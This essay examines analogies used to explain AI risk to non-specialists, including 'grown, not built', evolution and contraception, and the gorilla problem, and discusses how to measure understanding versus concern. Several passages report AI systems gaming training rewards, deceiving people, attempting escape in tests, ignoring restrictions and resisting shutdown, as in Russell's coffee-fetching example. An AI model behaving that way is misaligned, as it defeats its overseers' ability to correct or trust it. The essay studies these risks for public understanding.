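# Analogies for Explaining AI Risk to Non-Specialists: Understanding and Motivation

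## How analogies work, and how understanding and motivation are measured

Researchers, campaigners and journalists use analogies to explain to non-specialists how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm. They have compared AI to nuclear weapons, to drugs that need approval before sale, and to a new species that might be to humans what humans are to gorillas. They are often describing an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity.

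An analogy can help people explain how an AI system might go wrong. It can also make them more worried and more willing to support a law or sign a petition. Evidence that it does one is not evidence that it does the other, so researchers need to measure each separately and distinguish the analogy's effect from that of the rest of the message.

### What carries over from source to target

An analogy applies relations from a familiar thing, the source (psychologists also call it the base), to an unfamiliar thing, the target, so that the listener can draw conclusions about the target. The mapping lists which parts and relations of the source correspond to which in the target. A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, often in a word or phrase, and leaves the listener to work out the comparison. In *When the analogy breaks down*, the science educator Keith Taber (2001) treats the statement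 that an atom is *like* a tiny solar system as an analogy, and the statement that it *is* one as either a metaphor or a bad mistake. By that test, "AI systems are grown" is a metaphor. It becomes an analogy when the speaker explains what corresponds to the seed, the soil and the gardener.

The atom is also the worked example in a leading theory of how people interpret analogies. In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) argued that sharing more features does not necessarily make a comparison better. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something, and the comparison would be no better if both were cylindrical. Gentner separates attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). Relations can also link other relations, as when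 the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. In this theory, the listener pairs up the objects, discards their attributes and keeps relations, preferring those that form a connected system. Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

| Solar system (source) | Atom (target) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Nucleus | Objects correspond |
| Planet | Electron | Objects correspond |
| Sun attracts planet | Nucleus attracts electron | Carries over |
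| Sun is more massive than planet | Nucleus is more massive than electron | Carries over |
| Planet revolves around sun | Electron revolves around nucleus | Carries over, in the simple school model |
| Attraction causes the revolving | Attraction causes the revolving | Carries over, in the simple school model |
| Sun is yellow | None | Drops out: an attribute |
| Sun is hotter than planet | None | Drops out: a relation outside the system |
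| Planets attract one another | Electrons attract one another | False: electrons repel one another |

"Hotter than" is as much a relation as "more massive than", but Gentner argues that mass belongs to a set of facts that constrain each other. For a planet (1) and the sun (2), F = G·m₁m₂/R² = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂, where F is the force between them, m is mass, a is acceleration, R is the distance and G is a constant. For an electron and a nucleus, electric charges replace the masses in the force term, so F = k·q₁q₂/R² = m₁a₁ = m₂a₂, where q is charge and k is another constant. Temperature appears in neither set of equations, so a listener with even a vague sense of how orbits work does not apply it to the atom.

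If the sun's pull on a planet weakened, the distance between them would grow, other things being equal. By analogy, a student could correctly infer, without any lesson on atoms, that an electron under a weaker pull would sit farther from its nucleus.

The same student could just as easily conclude that electrons attract one another, because planets do, but electrons repel one another, as Taber points out. Systematicity, if anything, favours the mistaken inference, because the attraction between planets is a relation in the same gravitational system as the sun's pull. Only a fact about electrons rules it out. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, accepts that inferences from analogies may be false and lists checks on them. The structure has to be consistent, the conclusion must not contradict what one knows of the target, and if the listener has a goal, the conclusion should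 be relevant to it. A lay audience is badly placed to check a conclusion against the target because it knows too little about the target. Even the orbits in the table hold only for a simplified atom. Planets follow precise paths, whereas electrons have no exact location or trajectory, as the University of Illinois' *Why do Atoms Look Like the Solar System?* explains.

A listener may also know less about the source than the speaker assumes. Taber (2013), in *Upper secondary students' understanding of the basic physical interactions*, asked just over a hundred English students aged 15 to 18 parallel questions about a simple atom and a simple solar system. Nearly all could name the type of force at work in the solar system, and few could for the atom. But only a little over half expected planets to act on one another, and most failed to apply Newton's third law (two bodies pull on each other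 equally hard) to either system. In Taber's earlier interviews, some students suggested that planets repel each other, perhaps reasoning backwards from the atom. The Royal Society of Chemistry's classroom exercise *The atom and the solar system* comes with a warning that many students need help to recognise which aspects of an analogy matter. Taber's survey measured comprehension, but it had no comparison group that had never met the analogy, so it cannot show whether the analogy helps.

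Gentner's own evidence is about how people interpret comparisons. Participants wrote out what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them, and judges classified each statement as an attribute or a relation. Relations were more common than attributes, and participants gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most about relations. These results support the theory, but they don't show whether anyone learned something new about cigarettes or felt less inclined to smoke.

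### Three ideas that AI-risk analogies are for

Most AI-risk analogies are meant to convey one or more of three ideas, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states all three fairly plainly.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The goals "get the coin" and "go to that place" had produced the same behaviour during training, and the agent had learned the wrong one.

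Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no clear path to regaining control. Loss of control is different from misalignment. A chatbot that threatens a user, as one early system did, is misaligned, but its developer can still withdraw it. For control to be lost, a system would also need the ability to get around its overseers and enough access to the outside world to do so.

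The remaining idea is that developers write a procedure for training a model, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, the model produces an output, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of millions or billions of internal connections to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over an enormous number of examples. The result is a working system whose behaviour its developers cannot fully predict.

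An analogy that explains one of these ideas may not help explain another. The gorilla analogy helps explain loss of control, but a listener could fully understand that point and still believe that programmers type in a chatbot's answers. A comprehension test therefore has to measure understanding of the specific idea the speaker was trying to explain.

### Measuring comprehension, and the feeling of it

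Comprehension is what a person can correctly state, explain or infer about the target, here AI risk, after hearing the explanation. Remembering that gorillas depend on human goodwill does not by itself show comprehension, because that is a fact about gorillas.

The easiest thing to test is whether people can recall what the explanation contained. Misconception items are more revealing because they include a wrong answer that people believe. One such item appears in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog. Respondents were asked what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt, and 28% correctly chose guessing the next words from learned patterns. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% correct.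 The "grown, not built" comparison is meant to correct the belief that AI follows a script, so an item like this could be used to test whether it does.

A researcher can also ask people to explain the idea in their own words, and have judges score the answers without knowing which text each person read. This catches people who only half understand a phrase but could still pass a multiple-choice test. It takes more work, and online respondents can get a chatbot to write the answer for them.

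The most demanding measure is transfer, which means using what was learned to answer a question the explanation did not cover. For example, after people hear the coin story, a researcher could describe a warehouse system that managers reward for fewer accident reports. The reports stop, but the injuries continue. Someone who understood alignment should see that the system pursued the measure it was given rather than what the managers wanted. The new case should look unlike the old one, because people tend to notice surface resemblance first. Gentner reports an experiment in which participants had to build a persuasive analogy for a scenario that matched a film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low.

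Felt understanding is a person's own sense of having understood, which can rise even when comprehension does not. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale ("How well do you feel you understand this?"), which is quick and inexpensive, but the result is easily mistaken for learning. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI and took a 16-item test on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 35% claimed a "working knowledge", compared with 31% of middling scorers and 24% of low scorers, so the self-ratings only weakly distinguished the groups. On policy, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge resembled the low scorers more than the high scorers, with 46% of them supporting unrestricted development, compared with 39%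 of low scorers.

### Measuring motivation

Motivation covers interest, concern, the priority a person gives to the issue, support for a policy, and action. A person can show some of these without the others. Concern is easy to express, while priority is harder to inflate if respondents have to rank AI against, say, housing or health care. People's support for a policy depends heavily on which policy they are asked about, and they can support several that conflict. In the Bryson Gillette survey, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among low scorers, but 39% of that group also supported unrestricted development. Action, such as writing to a representative or giving money, is the strongest evidence but the hardest to collect, and many researchers instead ask what people intend to do.

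Comprehension and concern can each rise without the other. The figures below are invented and describe 100 people who answered questions before and after reading a leaflet on AI risk.

| | More concerned | No more concerned |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands better** | 20 | 15 |
| **Understands no better** | 40 | 25 |

Sixty of the hundred became more concerned, so a campaign that measured only concern would count the leaflet a success. But 40 of them had learned nothing. Perhaps the leaflet mentioned nuclear weapons and they began to fear AI too, without any idea of how an AI system might fail, or perhaps they trusted the author. The 15 in the top right-hand cell could explain the danger correctly but were no more concerned, because they thought it remote or expected engineers to fix it in time. Learning made little difference to concern in this example. Of the 35 who understood better, 20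 (57%) became more concerned, compared with 40 (62%) of the 65 who did not understand better.

Survey data give some reason to take the bottom left-hand cell seriously. In Bryson Gillette's sample, 70% of low scorers were concerned about the long-term impacts of AI. Knowledge and worry did go together to some extent, since 79% of high scorers but only 48% of low scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Part of that gap may come from the test, because people who have heard and believed warnings about AI will tend to know some of the correct answers, such as that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. The survey measured both comprehension and motivation, which few do, but it didn't test any analogies.

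### What the control group has to read

Suppose people who read a leaflet built around a gorilla analogy end up more concerned than people who read nothing. The leaflet has had an effect, but the analogy may not have contributed to it. The readers also learned that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, which might alarm them without the analogy. Giving the control group an unrelated article evens out the time spent reading, but it doesn't separate the effect of the analogy from the effect of that information.

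To isolate the effect of an analogy, researchers have to randomly assign people to read one of two texts that contain the same facts, one with the analogy and one without. Gentner's theory suggests how to write the second text. Gentner discusses both "the hydrogen atom is like our solar system" and "the hydrogen atom is a central force system", which conveys much the same relations without mentioning the sun or planets. The equivalent for the gorilla analogy would be a passage explaining that a system much better than people at planning could come to decide matters that people care about. Adding a third group that reads nothing about AI would also let researchers measure the effect of the facts alone.

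Matching the facts in an analogy and a plain text takes care, because a good analogy implies things it doesn't state. Most readers know that humans took over the gorillas' forests without any ill will toward gorillas, and they may infer that an AI system could do great harm without hating anyone. If the plain text omits that point, the two groups receive different information, and a difference in their answers may come from the omission.

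## The case that analogies teach people about AI risk

If analogies teach, people who read a leaflet with one should understand AI risk better than people who read the same facts without it. The argument for expecting this starts with the background knowledge that newcomers lack. An AI researcher who hears that a model tried to avoid shutdown in a test already knows roughly how developers train models, why a training score can reward the wrong thing, and how little anyone can learn by inspecting the finished system. A newcomer without this background may find the report absurd, or assume that a programmer wrote the behaviour in. An analogy gives that person a set of connected ideas to reason with, taken from something familiar, such as a vegetable garden.

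### Inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, claims in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that speakers systematically underestimate this gap, which he calls inferential distance. The entry *Inferential Distance* on the discussion site LessWrong defines it as the number of steps or concepts that one person has to get across before another can follow the point.

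He traces the mistake to life in small hunter-gatherer bands. Someone who discovered an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis was or why they should drink water. Explanations rarely needed more than one step, and a person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably lying or foolish. He argues that modern experts still go back one step when they need to go back several, and that their listeners still take the missing steps as a sign that the speaker is a crank. The evolutionary story is speculative, but even without it, starting from something the listener already accepts and including every step is good advice.

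For AI risk, the steps add up quickly. To see why a chatbot that behaves well in testing might behave badly later, a listener needs something like this:

1. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) until its outputs score well. They don't write the outputs themselves.
2. The score depends on what the model does, whatever aim lies behind it.
3. More than one aim can produce the same high-scoring outputs.
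4. Aims that coincide during training can come apart once the model has new abilities or options.
5. Developers can't reliably tell from the weights which aim the model has.

Many respondents in the survey on Punya Mishra's blog thought that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. Someone who believes this gets stuck at step 1 and can't use the rest. A speaker with an hour and a patient audience could teach all five steps. A speaker with ten minutes might prefer an analogy, because anyone who has grown tomatoes already understands a version of steps 1 and 5, and anyone who knows why people use contraception understands most of steps 2, 3 and 4. Gentner's idea of systematicity suggests that this might work because the listener carries over a connected system instead of assembling it one fact at a time.

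The speaker also has to leave things out. People who write explanations for outreach advise reducing an expert's picture of the subject to a coarser one and then fitting it to what the listener already believes, rather than translating it piece by piece into simpler words. A poster made for the campaign group PauseAI included too much detail. It was meant to show that a general AI can do many different tasks, and it contrasted a narrow AI, which learns chess by playing, with a general AI, which invents a chess program and uses it as a tool. The chess program distracted from the point, and one reader took the poster to mean that a general AI is an AI that makes chess AIs.

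One way to catch such failures is to ask what a listener's summary of the explanation would have to contain. Leticia García Martínez applies Yudkowsky's advice similarly in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She recommends replacing jargon with a description of the thing itself, and not mentioning AI systems that scheme until the listener knows how such systems work and why they might scheme.

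### Collecting analogies

Finding a good analogy takes trial and error, so people who do outreach have started to pool their attempts. One bank stores analogies in the form "A is like B in that C", and readers can submit points for and against each. Matthijs Maas of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, catalogued 55 ways of framing AI, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon, and worked out what some of them imply for policymakers.

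Many entries in such a list will teach nobody anything. "AI might do more harm than good, like cigarettes" adds very little to its own first half, and it invites an argument about cigarettes. An analogy is more useful when it supports a conclusion the listener would not otherwise have reached. It then has the shape of an argument:

- C is true of B.
- A resembles B in the respects that make C true.
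- Therefore C is probably true of A.

A sceptic can deny the analogy's claim about the familiar case, or can accept that claim and deny that AI is similar in the relevant way. The second objection is usually more instructive, because both people then have to say which features of AI matter. Some outreach workers advise using several analogies for the same point, so that the listener doesn't treat any one of them as proof.

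These collections record what enthusiasts and critics think of an analogy, not what listeners could explain after hearing it, so an analogy's popularity is weak evidence that it teaches.

### "AI is grown, not built"

García Martínez, who briefed UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, credits this phrase to *The Compendium* (2024) by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and others. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same comparison in "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

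AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training an AI to growing a plant, in enough detail for readers to match the parts of one to the other. The AI's weights start as random numbers, and developers supply the conditions in which an automatic procedure adjusts them, much as a gardener supplies water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA or photosynthesis.

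| Growing a plant (source) | Training a model (target) | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener | Developers | Yes: both set conditions and judge the result |
| Water, soil, sunlight | Data and computing power | Yes |
| Growth, which the gardener need not understand | Automatic adjustment of the weights | Partly: developers wrote the procedure |
| DNA, which is hard to read as a forecast of behaviour | Trained weights | Yes, as far as legibility goes |
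| Seed, which settles the species | Untrained network of random weights | No |
| Growth that continues by itself | Model in use after training | No |

The most useful inference from this mapping is that a model can behave in ways nobody programmed. A gardener with bitter cucumbers can't find the bitterness and delete it. Similarly, Soares explains in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that when an AI tries to escape in a laboratory test, engineers can't find a line of code that sets "escape lab" to true and change it to false. People wrote the training code but don't understand the model it produced.

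A listener can then infer that repairs will have uncertain results. The gardener can change the watering but may get a different problem. Soares gives two chatbot examples. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to stop flattering its users so much, which by his account largely didn't work. Elon Musk's company retrained its chatbot Grok to be less "woke", and Grok began to call itself "MechaHitler".

Comparing a model's weights to DNA can also help readers infer that studying the weights gives engineers limited insight into the model's behaviour. Biologists have linked many genes to particular traits, but they would struggle to predict from a person's DNA how that person will behave across a wide range of situations. AI Frontiers adds that engineers know even less about how a model's weights relate to its behaviour.

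The errors come mostly from the bottom half of the table. A tomato seed contains the plan for a tomato plant whatever soil it grows in, but an untrained network contains almost no plan, and what it becomes depends heavily on the data and scoring that developers choose. A listener who reasons from the seed could conclude that an AI system has a fixed nature that its developers merely bring out, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. The same listener might expect a chatbot to keep growing after its release, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare the language models of 2024 to people with a form of amnesia, because the models retained information about events up to the end of their training but not about yesterday's conversation.

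"Not built" is also misleading if a listener takes it literally. The book's *Resources for Chapter 2* describes AIs as code running on computers, though unlike traditional handcrafted software. Engineers design the network, write the training procedure and choose when to stop. A listener who pictures a plant might not hold developers responsible for a model, and might see less point in rules on how companies train and test models.

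The essayist W. F. Twyman Jr. takes up the phrase in *AI Is Grown, Not Built*. He worries that the average man on the street believes AI is simple code that engineers can decipher, and he corrects this with a memory of his Uncle Will, who grew peaches, beans and watermelons behind a house that people had built. To come up with his own example, Twyman must have understood the distinction between growing and building, not just remembered the words. But he also calls the growth of crops a "magical black box" and concludes that no one understands how generative AI works. This overstates how little people understand about crops and, to a lesser degree, about AI. García Martínez quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understood maybe 3% of how the systems work. One essay can't show how many other people understand the distinction or make the same overstatement.

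It is also unclear whether listeners learn from the phrase itself. García Martínez follows it with a plain explanation of how neural networks differ from traditional software, and a listener could learn the same things from the explanation alone. She values the phrase partly because a politician can remember it and repeat it to other people.

### Training compared with natural selection

The plant comparison explains why a model might do something unexpected, but not why a model trained to be helpful might end up with a different aim. Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to explain that, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For".

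| Human evolution (source) | AI training (target) |
|---|---|
| Selection for passing on genes | Adjustment towards high-scoring outputs |
| Ancestral environment | Training environment |
| Sexual desire; a taste for sugar and fat | Whatever drives the training produces |
| In that environment, the desires lead to children and good nutrition | In training, the drives lead to helpful behaviour |
| Contraception; sucralose | New abilities and options |
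| People satisfy the desires without the original result | The system satisfies its drives without being helpful |

Natural selection acted on the results of human behavior without giving humans a general desire to pass on their genes. Ancestors who enjoyed sweet and fatty food sought out energy, survived and had children, so the enjoyment spread. As long as sweet things were nutritious, it made no practical difference that people wanted the taste rather than the energy. People later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy, and contraception, which allows sex without reproduction.

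The book argues that developers are in a similar position. They can't directly give a chatbot a desire to help people, so they reward it when people express approval. A drive to obtain approval would earn the same reward as a drive to help. AI Frontiers describes an extreme case in which a far more powerful system finds that it can get the most expressions of happiness by drugging people. In Bengio and colleagues' example, the agent that went to the coin's old location had a simpler version of the same fault. An advantage of the evolution analogy is that lay readers are themselves the example.

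Soares takes the comparison further on Clearer Thinking, to a conclusion that a newcomer probably wouldn't reach alone. Imagine an observer of early humans with two theories. According to theory T₁, humans care about reproducing. According to T₂, they care about other things that happen to result in children, and will invent contraception when they can. Both theories predict that early humans will have many children, and more as they become more intelligent. If E is the observation that they do, Bayes' rule gives

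P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)].

When both theories make E equally likely, the last fraction is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds. So a model's helpfulness in training needn't be evidence that it has the intended aim. Soares looks instead for cases where the theories make different predictions. He points to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, even though the same chatbots, when asked how to help someone with symptoms of psychosis, would say the person should get some sleep.

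However, the fraction isn't always 1. If a model behaves well across thousands of varied tests that experts designed to make it misbehave, that result is more likely under T₁ than under T₂. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the tests distinguish the two theories, so a listener who remembers only that good behaviour proves nothing has drawn too strong a conclusion.

Most people think contraception is a good thing, but to feel the force of the analogy they also have to take the side of natural selection, for which contraception is a failure, and see humans in the role of the AI. Natural selection doesn't really have a side, and Soares accepts in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that evolution can't want anything. He doesn't think this makes the situation any better, since human desires diverged from reproduction anyway.

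### How far training differs from evolution

The main objection is that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, in ways that affect the conclusion. In a review of the book posted on X, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that AI developers try to produce models that stay helpful in unfamiliar situations, whereas nothing steered evolution towards creatures that would go on maximising reproduction in such situations. Developers can watch a model in many environments, including ones they designed to expose bad behaviour. They can also shape it in finer detail, look inside it to a limited extent, and train it away from a general desire for power.

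*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* turns this objection into a rival analogy. Breeders decide which animals to favour and what environment they live in, as developers decide on data and rewards. The essay's example is the dog. Humans turned wolves into companions with lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay argues that gradient descent should do better still, because it corrects each weight directly, while a breeder has to wait for a lucky mutation. A genome also cannot represent an idea like "what humans want from a companion", whereas a language model can, and training can tie that idea to behaviour. The essay concedes that understanding what developers want is different from acting on it, and it also imagines superintelligent dogs that replace humanity with better owners.

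Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, disputes the step in the evolution analogy where technology arrives. Evolution heavily optimized brains that learned during a lifetime, but nearly everything they learned was lost at death. Once humans could pass on substantial knowledge, their abilities grew suddenly. Pope argues that AI developers don't have this flaw to overcome, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model. He concludes that the sudden human leap is a poor guide to what AI will do. This objection concerns how abruptly new abilities appear, and a model could still have the wrong aim if they appeared gradually.

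Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes are very different, but draw a gloomier conclusion from this. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to the book, starts with the size of the human genome. It has about 3 billion DNA bases, and each holds 2 bits because it can take four values, for a total of 750 megabytes. Natural selection had to fit everything it contributed to the human brain into part of that space. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. The gap is large, though storage is only a crude measure of what a system has learned.

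Genes had so little room, they argue, that selection favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Genes couldn't encode a complete guide to when deception would help, and making people really care about their friends was a simpler way to produce that appearance. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns in a model, so it relies less on that shortcut. A model can learn to predict what a friendly person would write without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person would write without getting drunk.

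Both sides therefore argue from the same fact, that a model has room for both a detailed idea of what its developers want and a detailed imitation of someone who wants it. The analogies to dogs and early humans can't settle which of these training tends to produce, so researchers have to find out by studying models.

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, gives MacAskill a different answer in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says the book uses evolution to illustrate one specific point and doesn't rest its main case on it. The point is that the link between a training target and what a much smarter system ends up pursuing is complex and contingent. He then makes the argument without evolution. Training for success tends to produce many internal drives that, on balance, lead to success in training. Existing models show signs of such a mixture, some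 of it very strange, and developers' fixes seem to hide the problem without removing its cause. For example, a model may follow its restrictions in one language but ignore them when the user switches to Portuguese.

He uses another analogy to argue against the hope that developers can ensure safety through testing. Someone who gives a general only one new soldier a day may feel safe from a coup, but tests done while the general is too weak to stage one don't reliably show what the general will do with a large enough army.

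How much the objection matters depends on what the speaker is trying to teach. In a reply to the question *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes considers evolution a perfectly fine example of the narrow point that a system trained with a reward need not have the goal of maximising it, though he says other examples would also work. None of the critics' objections refute this point, and it's the one a newcomer lacks. The claim that alignment will almost certainly fail needs the rest of the book's argument, and a listener who inferred it from the contraception example alone would be more confident than the analogy warrants.

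Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against loose comparisons, such as ranking language models at the "lizard stage" or "insect stage" of evolution. They recommend specific, narrow analogies, used with care.

### What better teaching would look like

A test of this view should measure whether readers can apply what they learned to a new case, and should include a comparison group that reads the same facts in plain words. For example, participants could be told that a chatbot advised a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and that a minister ordered the company to delete the instruction responsible. If the view is right, people who read the "grown, not built" analogy should be more likely than the comparison group to answer that there is probably no such instruction, and that the company will have to retrain or restrict the model and then test it again.

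A question for the evolution analogy could describe a tutoring program trained on pupils' satisfaction ratings. The program earns excellent ratings in a year-long pilot, and the school now wants it to set the exams. A good answer would point out that a program could earn those ratings by helping pupils learn or by merely pleasing them, and that setting exams would give the second kind of program an easy new way to please pupils.

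An analogy should help mainly with the cases it maps onto. Reading about plants should help people with the minister but do little to help them with the tutor. An analogy should also lead to its own specific mistakes. If readers of the plant comparison are more likely to believe that a chatbot keeps growing after its release, they are reasoning from the analogy, though to a false conclusion. People who know how training works should gain least, because they already know the intermediate steps.

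The analogy could raise or lower concern. A reader who had trusted programmers to control every response might become more worried, while one who had thought only a conscious, evil machine could scheme might become less worried. If the analogy raised concern but its readers did no better than the others on the minister and tutor cases, it would have motivated them without teaching them the intended lesson.

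## The case that analogies persuade without explaining

Some critics think a vivid comparison often gives listeners a definite picture of how AI will behave, and that listeners find it convincing because it is definite, whether or not there is evidence for it. They would probably come away more worried and feeling well informed.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett's *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) collects ten comparisons made by people who warn or write about AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said AI was sort of like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compared the problem to predicting how octopuses will think by studying only their ancestor, the sea snail. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared AI to nuclear weapons, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to an engineered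 virus, and the journalist Ezra Klein to summoning something unknown through a portal. Yudkowsky compared it to an unseen actress who, for now, plays the character that users meet.

Barnett accepts that an analogy can help someone new to a concept. But he objects that listeners then mistake it for an argument, and that speakers often mean it as one, although most of these analogies establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work. Even a speaker who intends only an illustration can leave listeners with what he calls a "detailed-yet-false picture".

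He also thinks speakers pick comparisons for the image they produce. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear your face off as an adult. He asks why the comparison is to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. One dangerous pet proves that a gentle upbringing *can* produce a dangerous adult, but not how often it does. Estimating that would require gathering every relevant case, good and bad, and working out what proportion went badly.

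A reader replied that the retriever is the more selective example, since people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. Barnett answered that researchers don't generally breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas developers do select AI systems for it. Both points are fair, but they lead to different proportions because the reader is counting all wild species and Barnett only animals that people have bred for many generations. A newcomer can't judge which count is relevant, because that depends on how closely training resembles breeding.

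The weakness in Barnett's argument is that he claims analogies plant false pictures in listeners' minds, but his evidence is quotations from speakers. When readers pressed him on the comparison of AI to aliens, he admitted that he couldn't prove what other people imagine. He said he pictures a Hollywood species bent on something like extermination, with no history or culture in common with ours. One reader thought "alien" suggested only that we have no idea what AI will do, since aliens might be friendly, hostile or indifferent. If two people who follow the subject closely interpret one word so differently, a speaker can't count on a lay audience to interpret it as intended.

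### What is missing from the gorilla comparison

The gorilla comparison is a good test of Barnett's objection because its best-known users have also written out the argument behind it. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, gives the standard version. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

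In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem, and he was still explaining it to a mass audience in late 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

| Gorillas and humans (source) | Humans and AI (target) | Does it carry over? |
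|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | Humans | Objects correspond |
| Humans | Superintelligent machines | Objects correspond |
| Ancestors of gorillas gave rise to humans by accident | People build AI on purpose | No: people can choose the design, or stop |
| Humans are cleverer, though weaker | Machines would be cleverer | Only if "cleverer" means the same in both |
| Cleverness led to language, technology and large societies | Left open | The speaker has to supply it |
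| Humans want the gorillas' land | Left open | The speaker has to supply it |
| Gorillas' survival depends on humans | Humans' survival would depend on machines | This is the conclusion |

In September 2026, a critic who had repeatedly heard the comparison on political podcasts objected that it leaves listeners with a picture of helplessness without showing which capacities would give a machine that power over us. Podcast guests go from describing a system that is better at some task to describing one that is smarter in general, and then one that pursues its own goals. The shift is easy to miss because "intelligence" has several meanings. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills, while Bostrom has used it roughly to mean skill in finding means to an end. A system could be intelligent by either definition and still have no control over anybody.

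KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), a US public radio interview, gives an idea of what this is like for a listener. The host, Scott Simon, began by asking how machines that we program, and can turn on and off, could undo us. Bostrom answered with the gorilla analogy. A few questions later, Simon asked whether we couldn't just pull the plug. Bostrom explained only then that a system as smart as a human being could anticipate our actions and take countermeasures. Simon may have been asking on his listeners' behalf, but the analogy hadn't explained why we might be unable to turn the machines off.

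In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) tried to extend the comparison between humans and other great apes to cover the off switch. He asked whether the other apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had a little off switch at the back of the neck. The image is memorable, but it works only for someone who already believes that the machine would anticipate an attempt to switch it off.

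Russell treats the comparison as a starting point. He writes that the thought of making something smarter than yourself brings on a queasy feeling, but that if this feeling is all one has to go on, the only plausible response is to try to ban the development of human-level AI. He dislikes that idea and doubts that anyone could enforce it. He thinks the only approach likely to work is to understand *why* better AI might be a bad thing. So for Russell, the difference between motivation and understanding matters in practice, because an audience that is only worried can ask for nothing but a ban and would need to understand the problem to ask for safer designs as well.

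In a later essay, Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, puts the comparison in three steps. Our intelligence gives us power over other species, we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and therefore we face the problem of keeping power over entities more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want and do. With that definition, it is fairly clear what a speaker would have to add:

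1. Some AI systems will be much better than people at the abilities that bring power, such as planning, persuading and hacking.
2. They will have the access they need to use those abilities against people who resist, for example to money, computer networks or humans willing to act for them.
3. They will pursue aims that conflict with what people want.
4. People will not be able to correct them or switch them off in time.

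A machine with such abilities and access, and no working off switch, would put people in the gorillas' position. The danger would come from conflicting aims, since a powerful machine whose aims matched people's might look after them very well.

Russell uses the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved, to argue that a machine's aims could conflict with ours. People can't state their purposes completely, so a machine that pursues the stated purpose may wreck something they forgot to mention. He imagines a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials. To explain the off-switch problem, he describes a machine that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it's switched off, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct.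 Both arguments assume a machine with a definite objective, and a critic might deny that today's chatbots have one. That critic would be disputing a stated premise, which is hard to do with the gorilla analogy.

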